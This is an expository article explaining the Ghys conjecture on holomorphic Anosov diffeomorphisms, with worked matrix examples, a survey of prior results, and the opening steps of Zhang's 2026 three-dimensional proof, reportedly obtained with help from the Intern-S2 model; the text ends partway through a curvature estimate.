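# The Proof of the Three-Dimensional Ghys Conjecture with the Intern-S2 Language Model

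## What the Ghys conjecture says

The French mathematician Étienne Ghys proposed the Ghys conjecture, which concerns chaotic maps on complex spaces, in 1995. On 29 September 2026 Jiesong Zhang, a postdoctoral researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, posted a proof of the case of complex dimension three to the preprint server arXiv. Zhang worked with Disheng Xu, a professor at Great Bay University in Dongguan, and with Intern-S2, a scientific AI model of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model to Solve First World-Class*, the laboratory announced the result on 15 October and said that a team at Peking University had verified the proof. 朱 (2026) reports in *我科学家首次用中国大模型攻克世界级数学难题* that Zhang had followed the problem since writing a doctoral thesis under Xu and Shaobo Gan. The theorem in Zhang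 (2026), *Codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms*, establishes the conjecture in every dimension, provided that the map contracts, or expands, in just one complex direction.

Roughly, Ghys conjectured that a map on a complex space can be chaotic in a certain very strong sense only if the space is an algebraic object, either a torus or a close relative of one, and the map is also algebraic in the right coordinates. On a torus, this means the map is multiplication by a matrix. The exact statement needs several definitions, most of which can be illustrated with two small matrices.

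### Anosov diffeomorphisms

A diffeomorphism is a smooth, invertible map f from a space to itself whose inverse is also smooth. The spaces here are compact manifolds, which look like ordinary flat space near each point and are finite in extent with no edge, like the surface of a ball or a doughnut. Dynamics studies the effect of applying f repeatedly. The points x, f(x), f(f(x)), and so on form the orbit of x. In a chaotic system, two orbits that start very close together soon separate, so a tiny error in the starting position makes long-term forecasts unreliable.

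An Anosov diffeomorphism does this everywhere and at a steady rate. At every point it contracts some directions and expands all the others. Ghys (1995), in *Holomorphic Anosov systems*, the paper that contains the conjecture, gives the usual definition. Write Df^n for the derivative of the n-fold iterate of f, which describes what n steps do to a tiny arrow v at a point. The map is Anosov if the arrows at each point split into two complementary families, E^s (stable) and E^u (unstable), which f carries to the corresponding families at the next point, and if there are constants c > 0 and λ > 1 such that, for every n > 0,

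‖Df^n(v)‖ ≤ c · λ^(−n) · ‖v‖ for every v in E^s,

‖Df^(−n)(v)‖ ≤ c · λ^(−n) · ‖v‖ for every v in E^u.

The first inequality means that stable arrows shrink exponentially as time runs forward. The second means that unstable arrows shrink exponentially as time runs backward, which is the same as growing exponentially as time runs forward. The same two constants must work at every point of the space, so the stretching cannot die away in any part of it.

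The standard example lives on the ordinary two-dimensional torus. Take the unit square and glue opposite edges together, so that a point leaving on the right comes back on the left. Then let

f(x, y) = (2x + y, x + y),

and throw away the whole-number parts. The matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Dekimpe (2016), in *A Users' Guide to Infra-nilmanifolds and Almost-Bieberbach groups*, calls the map probably the most famous of its kind; it goes by the name of Arnold's cat map, because Vladimir Arnold drew a cat on the square and showed how the map smears it. It makes sense on the torus because the entries are integers: two points that differ by whole numbers go to two points that differ by whole numbers. The determinant is 2·1 − 1·1 = 1, so the inverse matrix has integer entries too, and one can run the map backwards.

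Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks arrows that stay on the same line, solve t² − 3t + 1 = 0. They are (3 ± √5)/2, or about 2.618 and 0.382. Each step multiplies lengths by 2.618 along E^u, the direction (1, 0.618), and by 0.382 along E^s, the direction (1, −1.618). These directions are the same at every point, and the inequalities hold with c = 1 and λ = 2.618. An error along E^u of one millionth of the side of the square grows longer than the side by the fifteenth step.

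Every point with rational coordinates eventually returns to where it started. For example, (1/2, 1/2) goes to (1/2, 0), then to (0, 1/2), then back to (1/2, 1/2). Some other orbits come arbitrarily close to every point of the torus. Mathematicians call a map transitive if it has at least one such orbit.

Moving along E^s from any point traces a straight line of slope −1.618, which wraps around the square forever without closing up because its slope is irrational. This line is a stable leaf, and any two points on it draw together under iteration of f. The unstable leaves are lines of slope 0.618. For a general Anosov diffeomorphism the leaves curve and may have any dimension, but one stable and one unstable leaf still pass through each point, and each family fills the space. Sliding each point of one stable leaf along its unstable leaf until it meets another stable leaf gives a map between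 the two stable leaves, called the holonomy. For the cat map, the holonomy is a shift between parallel lines. In general, the definition guarantees only that the holonomy is continuous, and a good part of Zhang's proof shows that it is much smoother in the complex setting.

### The same matrix on a complex torus

A complex manifold of dimension d is a space that can be covered with patches of C^d, the space of lists of d complex numbers, so that the maps between patches are holomorphic. A map f is holomorphic if it is differentiable in the complex sense, which means that its derivative respects multiplication by i, so Df(iv) = i·Df(v). Squaring a complex number is holomorphic, but swapping i for −i is not, even though it is smooth. Since a complex number consists of two real ones, a complex manifold of dimension d has real dimension 2d, and a complex threefold has real dimension six.

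Being holomorphic is a far stronger condition than being smooth. It implies that every complex-valued holomorphic function on a compact connected complex manifold is constant, which matters repeatedly in this subject.

Complex tori are the simplest compact examples where chaotic dynamics are possible. A lattice Λ in C^d consists of all whole-number combinations of 2d vectors that are linearly independent over the real numbers. The complex torus C^d/Λ is C^d with two points treated as the same whenever they differ by an element of Λ. One convenient lattice uses the Gaussian integers Z[i], the numbers a + bi with a and b whole, in each coordinate. In complex dimension two, this gives the torus C²/Z[i]², which has four real dimensions.

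The cat matrix acts here as well, by (z, w) → (2z + w, z + w). This map preserves the lattice for the same reason as before, and it is holomorphic because it is multiplication by a matrix. The eigenvalues are still 2.618 and 0.382, but each eigenspace is now a complex line, which is a real plane. The map acts as one ordinary cat map on the real parts of z and w and as another on the imaginary parts. Each leaf is a copy of the complex plane that winds densely through the torus.

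E^s and E^u are complex lines here, and Ghys proves in one line that they are complex subspaces for every holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism. If v lies in E^s, then Df^n(iv) = i·Df^n(v). Multiplication by i preserves lengths in a suitable metric, so iv shrinks exactly as fast as v and must also lie in E^s. The argument for E^u is the same. Each leaf is therefore a complex manifold, but *Difféomorphismes holomorphes Anosov* (Cantat, 2004) notes that, a priori, the leaves vary only continuously from one to the next.

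### A threefold example

For dimension three, take the companion matrix of the polynomial x³ − x − 1, that is, the integer matrix built from its coefficients so that its eigenvalues are the polynomial's roots. It acts on C³/Z[i]³ by

(z₁, z₂, z₃) → (z₃, z₁ + z₃, z₂).

The matrix has integer entries and determinant 1, so it defines an invertible holomorphic map of the torus. Its characteristic polynomial has one real root, about 1.325, and a pair of complex roots, about −0.662 ± 0.562i, each of modulus about 0.869. The map is Anosov because none of these roots has modulus 1.

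The unstable direction E^u has complex dimension one. It is the complex line through (1, 1.755, 1.325), on which the map multiplies lengths by 1.325. Each of the two complex roots has its own complex line, on which the map multiplies lengths by 0.869 and rotates by about 140 degrees, in opposite directions for the two roots. These two lines span E^s, which has complex dimension two. The map preserves volume because 1.325 × 0.869 × 0.869 is 1, up to rounding.

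This example also shows why the definition includes the constant c. The vector (1, −2.08, 1) lies in E^s, but a single step lengthens it from about 2.5 to 3.05 because the two contracting lines do not meet at right angles. After four steps its length is down to 1.4, and it keeps shrinking from then on. The constant c allows for this initial growth, so the definition does not depend on how one measures length, as it would if it required shrinking at every step.

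Dekimpe uses the companion matrix of x³ − x² − 1 to show that the three-dimensional torus carries an Anosov diffeomorphism. Placing blocks of size two and three along the diagonal then gives one on every higher-dimensional torus.

### Infra-nilmanifolds

Tori are not the only spaces on which algebra produces Anosov diffeomorphisms. One can replace the group of translations of flat space, in which the order of two translations never matters, by a group in which it matters slightly. The Heisenberg group consists of triples (x, y, z) of real numbers with the multiplication

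(x, y, z) · (x′, y′, z′) = (x + x′, y + y′, z + z′ + y·x′).

Multiplying two elements in the opposite order changes only the last coordinate of the product, and elements whose other coordinates are zero commute with everything. A group is nilpotent if the failure to commute disappears in this way after finitely many stages. Dividing such a group by a lattice inside it, such as the triples of integers, gives a compact space that Dekimpe and others call a nilmanifold. When the group is flat space, the nilmanifold is a torus.

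An infra-nilmanifold is a nilmanifold or a quotient of one by a finite group of symmetries in which only the identity fixes any point. For example, the Klein bottle is obtained from the ordinary torus by identifying each point (x, y) with (−x, y + 1/2). It is still flat, and the torus covers it twice, but it is no longer a torus. For the complex version, Zhang (2026), in *Invariant complex structures for affine automorphisms*, starts from a nilmanifold whose complex structure (the rule for multiplying arrows by i) stays the same as one moves around by the group's own multiplication, and requires the finite symmetries to be holomorphic.

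An automorphism of such a space comes from an automorphism of the group. Mathematicians often also allow a translation afterwards and call the result an affine automorphism. On a torus, this is a map z → Az + b. If the map is Anosov, 1 is not an eigenvalue of A, so the equation Ap + b = p has a solution p, and moving the origin to p removes b.

An example from Cantat shows why the conjecture must cover more than tori. The matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 1) acts as an Anosov diffeomorphism on the two-dimensional complex torus T = C²/Λ², and we can apply it to both factors of T × T. We then form a quotient by identifying each pair (a, b) with (a + τ, −b), where τ is the point (1/2, 1/2). The matrix sends τ to itself, up to the lattice, so the map is well defined on the quotient and is still Anosov. The quotient has complex dimension four and is not a torus, for much the same reason that the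 Klein bottle is not.

### Two kinds of conjugacy

To say that a map "is" algebraic, one has to say what counts as the same map. Two maps f on X and g on Y are conjugate if there is an invertible map h from X to Y with

h ∘ f = g ∘ h.

Applying f and then changing coordinates by h gives the same result as changing coordinates first and then applying g. So h carries orbits of f to orbits of g, and periodic points to periodic points with the same period. The conjugacy is topological if h and its inverse are continuous, and biholomorphic if both are holomorphic.

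The gap between these is wide, already in the real case. Let s(x) = sin(2πx)/(20π) and add this small ripple to both coordinates of the cat map:

(x, y) → (2x + y + s(x), x + y + s(x)).

The new map is still Anosov, and a continuous change of coordinates h turns it into the old one, but no smooth change of coordinates can. Both maps fix the origin, and a smooth conjugacy would preserve the eigenvalues there, but the expanding eigenvalue has changed from 2.618 to 2.734. Zhang notes more generally that expansion rates at corresponding periodic points need not agree, so a topological conjugacy need not be even once differentiable.

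For this reason, the real counterpart of Ghys's conjecture, which goes back to Anosov and Stephen Smale, states only that every Anosov diffeomorphism of a compact manifold is topologically conjugate to an automorphism of an infra-nilmanifold. In *中国科研团队依托国产大模型 攻克三维Ghys猜想世界级数学难题*, a report for China Central Television, 盛 (2026) described that problem as still open in October 2026.

The ripple trick fails on C²/Z[i]². The function sin(2πz) repeats when z increases by 1 but not when z increases by i, so it does not define a function on the torus. No other formula works either, because holomorphic functions on a compact connected space are constant, which is the kind of rigidity Ghys had in mind.

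A biholomorphic conjugacy also preserves the complex structure of the torus, which a topological conjugacy can change. For example, the cat matrix also acts on the torus obtained by replacing the Gaussian integers with the lattice of numbers a + b√2·i, where a and b are integers. Stretching all imaginary parts by √2 carries the first system to the second, so the two are topologically, and even smoothly, conjugate. They are not biholomorphically conjugate. A biholomorphic map between the tori would come from a complex matrix, perhaps combined with a translation, that carries one lattice onto the other. The Gaussian lattice is closed under multiplication by i, and a complex matrix would preserve that property, but the second lattice contains 1 and not i.

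### The statement

With these terms in place, the conjecture reads as follows.

> Let X be a compact complex manifold and let f be a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of X. Then there are a complex infra-nilmanifold N, a holomorphic affine automorphism A of N, and a biholomorphic map h from X to N such that h ∘ f = A ∘ h.

After recalling the real conjecture, Ghys wrote more tentatively in 1995 that in the holomorphic case "it might be true" that such a conjugacy always exists. Ghys's 1995 paper proves this for complex surfaces (dimension two). Xu and Zhang (2024), in *On holomorphic partially hyperbolic systems*, still listed it as open even in dimension three.

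The conjecture assumes very little about the geometry of X. X can be any compact complex manifold with a holomorphic Anosov map f, and most compact complex manifolds look nothing like a torus. Under the conjecture, X must be an algebraic model and f an algebraic map. 赵 (2026), in *国内学者使用国产大模型攻克世界级数学难题*, described this to readers of *China Science Daily* as reducing chaotic trajectories to a neat algebraic model. The dynamics therefore determine what kind of space X is, but topological dynamics alone need not determine which space of that kind it is. For example, the two lattices above give different complex tori with the same topological dynamics.

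Nearly all the difficulty lies in showing that X is a complex torus. If it is, the entries of the matrix Df are holomorphic functions on a compact connected space, so they are constant and f is affine. But a complex manifold can be diffeomorphic to a torus without being a complex torus. In June 2026 Zhang still described it as unknown, in complex dimension three and above, whether such a manifold must be a complex torus if it has a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism.

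### Why dimension three is always codimension one

An Anosov diffeomorphism has codimension one, in the complex sense that Cantat and Zhang use, if E^s or E^u has complex dimension one. The name refers to the leaves tangent to the other bundle, whose complex dimension is one less than that of the whole space. It does not matter which bundle is one-dimensional, since replacing f by its inverse, which is also holomorphic, exchanges E^s and E^u.

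In dimension three this condition holds automatically. E^s and E^u are complex subspaces whose complex dimensions add up to three, and neither dimension can be zero. If there were no contracting directions, iterating the map would make volume grow without limit, which is impossible because the map sends a space of finite volume onto itself. The same argument applied to the inverse map shows that there must also be expanding directions. The dimensions of E^s and E^u are therefore 1 and 2, or 2 and 1. The companion matrix of x³ − x − 1 is an example of one splitting, and its inverse is an example of the other.

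This arithmetic depends on the complex structure. On a torus of real dimension six, the product of three cat maps is an Anosov diffeomorphism whose stable and unstable directions both have real dimension three. If the map were holomorphic, these directions would be complex subspaces, which have even real dimension, so the map cannot be holomorphic for any complex structure on the torus.

The codimension-one condition excludes some examples from dimension four on. The companion matrix of x⁴ − x³ − 1 acts on C⁴/Z[i]⁴ with one expanding eigenvalue, about 1.380, and three contracting ones, so it splits as 1 + 3 and satisfies the condition. Two copies of the cat matrix on the same torus split as 2 + 2, so they are excluded. Cantat's quotient of T × T also splits as 2 + 2. No example like it exists in codimension one, because X is then always a complex torus by Zhang's theorem. This is a sharper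 answer than Ghys asked for, since it involves no finite quotients and no nilpotent groups other than the translations of flat space.

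## What was known before 2026

### The real setting

The main tool in the real setting is a theorem that John Franks and Anthony Manning proved in papers published between 1969 and 1974. Their theorem is that every Anosov diffeomorphism of an infra-nilmanifold is topologically conjugate to an affine automorphism of that infra-nilmanifold. So if a space is a torus up to homeomorphism (a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse), any Anosov diffeomorphism of that space is topologically conjugate to an affine automorphism of a torus.

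The hard part is identifying the space, which is the content of the Anosov–Smale conjecture. Franks and Sheldon Newhouse proved that conjecture around 1970 for maps that contract, or expand, in only one real direction. As Zhang notes, their result does not apply to holomorphic maps, whose stable and unstable directions are complex subspaces and so have real dimension at least two.

The Franks–Manning conjugacy h and its inverse are Hölder continuous, which means that, for some constants C and α with 0 < α ≤ 1, they send any two points at distance t to points at distance at most C·t^α. In general one cannot expect h to be smooth, because a smooth conjugacy would preserve the eigenvalues of f at periodic points, and arbitrarily small changes to f can alter them.

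For the rippled cat map, h has no derivative at the origin. The map's expanding eigenvalue there is 2.734 instead of 2.618, so in suitable coordinates on the unstable leaf through the origin, h(2.734·t) = 2.618·h(t). It follows that h(t) shrinks like t^0.957 as t goes to 0, where 0.957 is log 2.618 / log 2.734, so the ratio h(t)/t grows without bound.

### Ghys's theorem in codimension one

Theorem B of Ghys states that, in every dimension, if the map has codimension one and is transitive, then the manifold is homeomorphic to a torus and the map is topologically conjugate to a linear automorphism of that torus. In dimension three the map automatically has codimension one, so transitivity is the only remaining hypothesis.

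Suppose that E^s has complex dimension one. (Ghys assumes this of E^u instead, which makes no difference.) Each stable leaf is a complex curve, and the holonomy along unstable leaves maps one such curve to another. By Ghys's Proposition 2.2, which does not assume transitivity, this holonomy is holomorphic, so E^u varies holomorphically.

To prove this, Ghys approximates the holonomy by going back n steps with f^(−n), crossing to the other curve by a smooth map that is almost the identity, and returning with f^n. The crossing is short because f^(−n) shrinks unstable leaves. A holomorphic map between complex curves multiplies tiny arrows by a complex number, which only rotates and rescales them, so f^(−n) and f^n turn tiny circles into tiny circles. Only the crossing distorts them, and this distortion tends to zero as n grows. The limit is the holonomy, which is therefore conformal (it preserves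 angles). An orientation-preserving conformal map between complex curves is holomorphic.

Ghys then gives each stable leaf a coordinate that identifies it with the complex plane C and in which f has the form z → az + b. In these coordinates every holonomy is a Möbius transformation, z → (az + b)/(cz + d). The test for such maps is the Schwarzian derivative,

S(h) = h‴/h′ − (3/2)·(h″/h′)²,

which vanishes exactly when h is Möbius.

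The argument that it vanishes combines analysis and combinatorics. For a fixed point x and a small piece R of its unstable leaf, the Schwarzian derivatives at x of the holonomies from x to the points of R form a set of complex numbers. Let δ be the diameter of this set. When the coordinate is rescaled, δ changes as an area does, so it defines a measure on the stable leaves. The map f stretches R until it covers several pieces of the same kind, and the diameter for the whole is at most the sum of the diameters for the pieces. Since the total measure cannot grow, the two must be equal at every stage. Connected sets in the plane can break up in this way only if the parts lie in a row, with no point in three of them. But R has real dimension at least two, so any division of it into very small pieces has points where three pieces meet, like the joints in a brick wall. So δ is zero, which means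 that the Schwarzian derivatives are all equal. The holonomy from x to itself is the identity, whose Schwarzian derivative is zero, so the others are zero too.

A Möbius transformation can send a finite point to infinity, as 1/z does at 0, so a holonomy that is well defined on a small disc might reach infinity before it covers the whole leaf. Transitivity of f prevents this, because the stable leaves then carry a measure that is positive on every disc and preserved by every holonomy. A Möbius holonomy takes each disc to a disc of equal measure, and a compactness argument shows that discs of bounded measure cannot become arbitrarily large. Each holonomy therefore extends to the entire leaf.

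A Möbius transformation from all of C onto C is affine, so loops in the manifold act on the stable coordinate by affine maps z → az + b. These maps have no fixed points, but z → az + b fixes b/(1 − a) unless a = 1, so every loop acts as a translation. Translations commute, so the group of loops is abelian, and theorems from topology then show that the manifold is homeomorphic to a torus. The Franks–Manning theorem gives the conjugacy.

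### Why surfaces are easier

Ghys's Theorem A applies to every holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of a compact complex surface, without further hypotheses. It shows that any such diffeomorphism is biholomorphically conjugate to a linear automorphism of a complex torus.

On a surface, E^s and E^u both have complex dimension one, so the argument applies to each. Both are holomorphic, and both families of leaves have Möbius holonomy. Together they give local coordinates on the surface with values in a product of two Riemann spheres, each being C with a point at infinity added. Ghys combines these coordinates into one map on the universal cover, which unwraps every loop in the surface, as the plane does for the torus. The map is injective, and its image is either C × C or the product of spheres with the graph of a homeomorphism removed. The second case is impossible because every Möbius transformation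 fixes a point of the sphere, so some loop would have to carry a leaf to itself, and none does. The image is therefore C², the loops act on it by translations, and the surface is C² divided by a lattice.

The classification of complex surfaces, which this proof does not use, gives a second way to finish. It implies that any compact complex surface homeomorphic to a torus is a complex torus, so a topological result like Theorem B would have been enough. Nobody has a comparable classification of complex threefolds.

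The conformal argument also breaks down in dimension three. For example, the companion matrix of x³ − 3x + 1, acting on C³/Z[i]³, contracts one complex direction by a factor of 0.347 and stretches two others by 1.532 and 1.879. After twenty steps, the stronger stretch exceeds the weaker by a factor of about 60, so a tiny round ball in an unstable leaf becomes a long, thin ellipsoid. In this example E^s is constant, hence holomorphic. But for an unknown map with similar rates, one would have to study the holonomy between unstable leaves, and the same growing factor could magnify the small error in the crossing. A conformal limit would also be the wrong goal, because a holomorphic map in two variables need not preserve angles.

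Ghys's method extends well to systems whose distortion stays bounded. Zhang (2023), in *On the global product structure for uniformly quasiconformal Anosov diffeomorphisms*, adapted the Schwarzian argument to transitive real maps whose iterates distort tiny spheres by a bounded amount, when E^u has real dimension two. Abouanass (2025), in *On global rigidity of transversely holomorphic Anosov flows*, classified a family of transitive flows on spaces of real dimension five. Abouanass writes that earlier techniques for such flows fail in higher dimensions partly because conformality is lost and a classification of threefolds is missing.

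### Cantat's theorem on projective manifolds

In 2004, Cantat instead restricted the space to projective manifolds, which are the solution sets of polynomial equations in complex projective space. Algebraic geometry has much stronger tools for such manifolds. Cantat proved that if E^s and E^u are both holomorphic, a torus covers the manifold finitely many times and the map comes from a linear automorphism of that torus. Cantat also proved that if the map has codimension one, the manifold is itself a complex torus and the map is linear. Neither result assumes transitivity, so the second settles the conjecture for projective threefolds.

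Cantat's proof starts from the fact that either rational curves (images of the Riemann sphere) cover the manifold, or its first Chern class, an invariant that measures how its tangent spaces twist, is zero. Cantat treats the two cases separately, with methods that have little in common with Ghys's.

Cantat calls the codimension-one part only a weak generalisation of Ghys's theorem, because any compact Kähler manifold homeomorphic to a torus is a complex torus. Kähler manifolds have a metric that is strongly compatible with the complex structure, and they include all projective manifolds and all complex tori. Theorem B therefore already gives the full conclusion for transitive maps on Kähler manifolds. But Ghys's conjecture allows any compact complex manifold, and a non-Kähler manifold can be homeomorphic to a torus without being a complex torus.

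### Nonstandard complex structures on tori

Some complex threefolds are diffeomorphic to the six-dimensional torus but are not complex tori. Sommese found them in 1975, building on Blanchard's 1953 work. *On volume preserving complex structures on real tori* (Catanese, Oguiso and Peternell, 2009) gives a compact construction.

Start with an elliptic curve C, which is a complex torus of dimension one. Over it, take a line bundle L of degree at least two, that is, a family of complex lines, one for each point of C, which twists as the point moves. A section of L chooses a point in each line. Choose two holomorphic sections s₁ and s₂ that are never zero at the same point. Over each point of C there is now a two-dimensional complex space, made of two copies of the line, and the pair (s₁, s₂) is a nonzero vector in it. Multiplication by the quaternions, the four-dimensional extension of the complex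 numbers, produces four vectors:

(s₁, s₂), (i·s₁, −i·s₂), (−s₂, s₁), (i·s₂, i·s₁).

The four vectors are independent over the real numbers. A combination of them with real coefficients a, b, c, d equals a complex 2 × 2 matrix applied to (s₁, s₂), and the determinant of this matrix is a² + b² + c² + d², so the combination is zero only if all four coefficients are zero. Over every point of C the vectors span a lattice, and the quotient by this lattice is a complex torus of dimension two. Since the vectors vary smoothly and are independent at every point, the total space is diffeomorphic to the product of C and a real four-dimensional torus, and this product is a six-dimensional torus.

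The complex structure retains the twist, and the anticanonical bundle can be used to detect it. A section of this bundle assigns a complex volume element to the tangent space at each point. The space of holomorphic sections has dimension one on a complex torus, but dimension 2·deg(L), which is at least four, on the Blanchard–Sommese threefold over an elliptic curve.

Catanese proved in *Deformation types of real and complex manifolds* that every deformation of a complex torus is again a complex torus, so gradually changing the lattice of an ordinary complex torus cannot produce these manifolds. Catanese and colleagues also considered the open question of whether a nonstandard torus can have a trivial canonical bundle, as a complex torus does. They ruled this out in dimension three when the manifold has a nonconstant meromorphic function (locally a quotient of holomorphic functions), and wrote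 that the case without such functions seemed difficult.

### Two results by Xu and Zhang

Nonstandard tori can support complicated holomorphic dynamics. In *On holomorphic partially hyperbolic systems* (*Journal of the European Mathematical Society*, 2025), Xu and Zhang studied holomorphic maps with a contracting direction E^s, an expanding direction E^u and a central direction E^c, in which any contraction or expansion is weaker. They proved that, on complex threefolds, if the leaves along E^c are compact and are the fibres of a fibration, then E^c is holomorphic and the induced map on the space of these leaves is a linear automorphism of a two-dimensional complex torus.

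In complex dimension five and higher, however, Xu and Zhang built holomorphic maps on nonstandard tori for which E^c is real analytic but not holomorphic on any open set. These maps are not Anosov, so they do not contradict Ghys's conjecture, but they show that a holomorphic map need not have holomorphic invariant directions.

In June 2026 Zhang proved that if a bi-Lipschitz map h conjugates a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism to an affine automorphism of an infra-nilmanifold, then h is biholomorphic for a suitable algebraic complex structure on the infra-nilmanifold. A map is bi-Lipschitz if it changes distances by at most a fixed factor in either direction.

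The idea is easiest to see on a torus with a linear map A that has a basis of eigenvectors. A bi-Lipschitz map has a derivative at almost every point, so h transports the complex structure to a bounded matrix J(x), defined almost everywhere, with

J(Ax) = A · J(x) · A⁻¹.

In the eigenvector basis, each application of A multiplies the entry of J in row i and column j by λᵢ/λⱼ. A preserves volume, so a bounded entry must be zero unless this ratio has modulus 1. If the ratio has modulus 1, the entry's absolute value is constant along orbits, so the entry is constant because A is mixing. J is then the same at every point, which makes the torus a complex torus. The map h satisfies the equations for a holomorphic map almost everywhere, and since h is Lipschitz, it is holomorphic.

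The obstacle is the hypothesis on h. The Franks–Manning theorem provides only a Hölder conjugacy, and a Hölder function may not be Lipschitz. For example, t^0.957 is Hölder but not Lipschitz at 0.

### The gaps in dimension three

For a threefold with E^s of complex dimension one, Ghys had shown that E^u is holomorphic and that the space is topologically a torus if some orbit is dense. Nobody had proved that a dense orbit must exist, although this would follow from the Anosov–Smale conjecture, which is open.

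Even for a transitive map, E^s was known only to be Hölder continuous. *On holomorphic partially hyperbolic systems* describes the holomorphy of the invariant directions as a major difficulty and says that in general they were not even known to be once differentiable. Ghys in 1995 and Cantat in 2004 wrote that they knew of no holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism with a non-holomorphic direction.

A topological conjugacy with a linear map of the six-dimensional torus does not determine the threefold's complex structure, so the threefold could still be either a complex torus or a nonstandard one. Cantat's theorem rules out the nonstandard case only for projective manifolds. Nonstandard tori are never projective, so the theorem does not settle the question for non-projective threefolds.

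## First step: the space is topologically a torus

The proof has three parts, each with its own theorem. The first, Theorem 1.1 in Zhang's paper, concerns only topology. Let f be a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of a compact complex manifold X of complex dimension d ≥ 2, and suppose that E^s has complex dimension one. Then X is homeomorphic to the real torus of dimension 2d, and f is topologically conjugate to a linear automorphism of that torus. This is Ghys's Theorem B without the assumption that some orbit is dense.

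In Ghys's coordinates, the holonomy between stable leaves is a Möbius transformation, which can send a finite point to infinity. Ghys needed the dense orbit only to rule this out, so that the holonomy carries one whole leaf to another. Zhang finds coordinates on the stable leaves in which the holonomy is multiplication by a complex number. Multiplication never sends a finite point to infinity, so Zhang doesn't need the dense orbit.

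For d = 2 the theorem is part of Ghys's Theorem A, so the new argument deals with d ≥ 3.

### Measuring across the unstable leaves

The natural object to study would be E^s itself, a complex line at each point that f contracts. But at this stage E^s is known only to vary Hölder continuously from point to point, so one cannot differentiate it. E^u is better behaved, because Ghys had already proved that it is holomorphic. Zhang therefore works with tangent arrows "modulo E^u": two arrows at a point count as the same if their difference lies in E^u. What remains at each point is a complex line, and together these lines form a holomorphic line bundle,

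L = T^(1,0)X / E^u,

where T^(1,0)X is the holomorphic tangent bundle, the family of all complex tangent spaces of X. Each element of L comes from exactly one arrow in E^s, so L is a copy of E^s that one can differentiate. It records how far an arrow points across the unstable leaves and ignores any movement along them.

Since Df maps E^u to itself, it also acts on L. Write Qₙ(x) for the action of n steps, from L at x to L at f^n(x). It contracts like E^s does: ‖Qₙ(x)‖ ≤ C·τ^n for some τ < 1. (As usual in such estimates, C stands for a constant that does not depend on x or n and may change from line to line.)

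Near any point there are holomorphic coordinates (z, w₁, …, w_{d−1}) in which the unstable leaves are the sets where z is constant. The unit vector in the z direction then gives a nonzero element e of L at every nearby point. Any invertible holomorphic function of z would work equally well as the first coordinate. Most of the proof goes into finding a choice of z that is compatible with f and unique up to replacing z by cz + b.

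On a torus with a linear map the choice is obvious. The inverse of the x³ − x − 1 matrix from the threefold example acts on C³/Z[i]³ by

(z₁, z₂, z₃) → (z₂ − z₁, z₃, z₁).

The map contracts one complex direction by a factor of 0.755 and expands the other two by 1.151. The function t = z₁ + 1.325·z₂ + 1.755·z₃ is constant on the unstable leaves, and each application of the map multiplies it by 0.755. On an unknown threefold, the proof has to construct such a function from the dynamics.

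### An invariant connection

To say whether an element of L changes as one moves from a point to its neighbour, one has to compare elements of two different complex lines. A connection is a rule for making this comparison, or, equivalently, for differentiating a section of L. If u is a function, the rule has the form

∇(u·e) = (du + u·A)·e.

Here du is the ordinary derivative of u, and A is a one-form, which takes a tangent vector and returns a complex number, the rate at which e is treated as changing in that direction. A section is called parallel if its derivative is zero.

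Zhang uses only connections that are "compatible" with the geometry in two ways. They must respect the holomorphic structure of L, and along each unstable leaf they must agree with a comparison that the leaves already supply, which geometers call the Bott partial connection. Follow two neighbouring unstable leaves side by side: their separation, as an element of L, then counts as constant. In the coordinates above these two conditions rule out every component of A except one, so that

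A = a·dz

for a single unknown function a. Locally one can always take a = 0. A smooth weighted average of such local choices gives a compatible connection ∇₀ on the whole of X.

The connection ∇₀ is not yet related to f, so Zhang pulls it back by f^n to get a connection ∇ₙ. To differentiate a section at x, ∇ₙ carries the section forward by f^n, differentiates it at f^n(x) with ∇₀, and carries the result back to x. The new connection is again compatible, because f is holomorphic and maps unstable leaves to unstable leaves.

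Do these connections settle down? The difference α = ∇₁ − ∇₀ is an ordinary one-form, since the du terms cancel, and it vanishes on E^u, since both connections treat that direction in the same way. The difference between ∇ₙ₊₁ and ∇ₙ is the pull-back of α by f^n. Its value on an arrow v at x is

α(Df^n(v_s)),

where v_s is the stable part of v. This part shrinks like τ^n, so the successive corrections are no larger than the terms of a convergent geometric series. The connections ∇ₙ therefore converge uniformly to a continuous compatible connection ∇, and pulling ∇ back by f leaves it unchanged.

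The condition along the unstable leaves is needed to keep the sequence from blowing up. If α had a component in an unstable direction, pulling it back would stretch that component by a factor of at least λ^n, up to a constant.

The same estimate proves that ∇ is unique. The difference β between two invariant compatible connections also vanishes on E^u, and it equals its own pull-back by f^n for every n. Hence ‖β‖ ≤ C·τ^n‖β‖, which is possible for large n only if β is zero.

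A toy example in one complex variable shows what information the limit holds. Near z = 0, the map

g(z) = z/(2 + 2z)

contracts by a factor of about 2. Start with a = 0 and pull back by g repeatedly. The value of a at the origin becomes −2, then −3, −3.5, −3.75 and so on towards −4, and each correction is half the one before because g halves tiny arrows at the origin. The limiting function is a(z) = −4/(1 + 2z). Now change the coordinate to

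t = z/(1 + 2z).

A short calculation gives t(g(z)) = t(z)/2, so in the coordinate t the map g is division by 2. The invariant connection is zero in this coordinate, so finding the connection is a way to find the coordinate that makes the map linear.

### Why the curvature vanishes

On X, unlike in the toy example, the function a may depend on all the coordinates, including those along the unstable leaves. If it did, the preferred coordinate on one stable leaf would not match the preferred coordinate on the next, and no single function t would work for both.

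The curvature of the connection measures this failure. In general, curvature is the infinitesimal change in an element of L when one carries it, parallel, around a tiny loop. For a compatible connection it is

R = dA = da ∧ dz.

The factor dz cancels any holomorphic change of a in the z direction, leaving only dependence on the other coordinates and any failure to be holomorphic in z. The connection is called flat when R = 0, which happens exactly when a is a holomorphic function of z alone.

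So far, though, a is only known to be continuous, so da might not exist in the ordinary sense. The ∇ₙ are smooth, so Zhang estimates their curvatures Rₙ and lets n grow.

To evaluate Rₙ on two arrows at x, one evaluates the original curvature R₀ on their images under Df^n. Because R₀ contains the factor dz, one of the two arrows counts only through its component across the unstable leaves, and this component shrinks. The other arrow can point anywhere, including along the direction that f stretches most. With Uₙ(x) for the restriction of Df^n to E^u at x, this gives

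|Rₙ(x)| ≤ C · ‖Qₙ(x)‖ · ‖Uₙ(x)‖.

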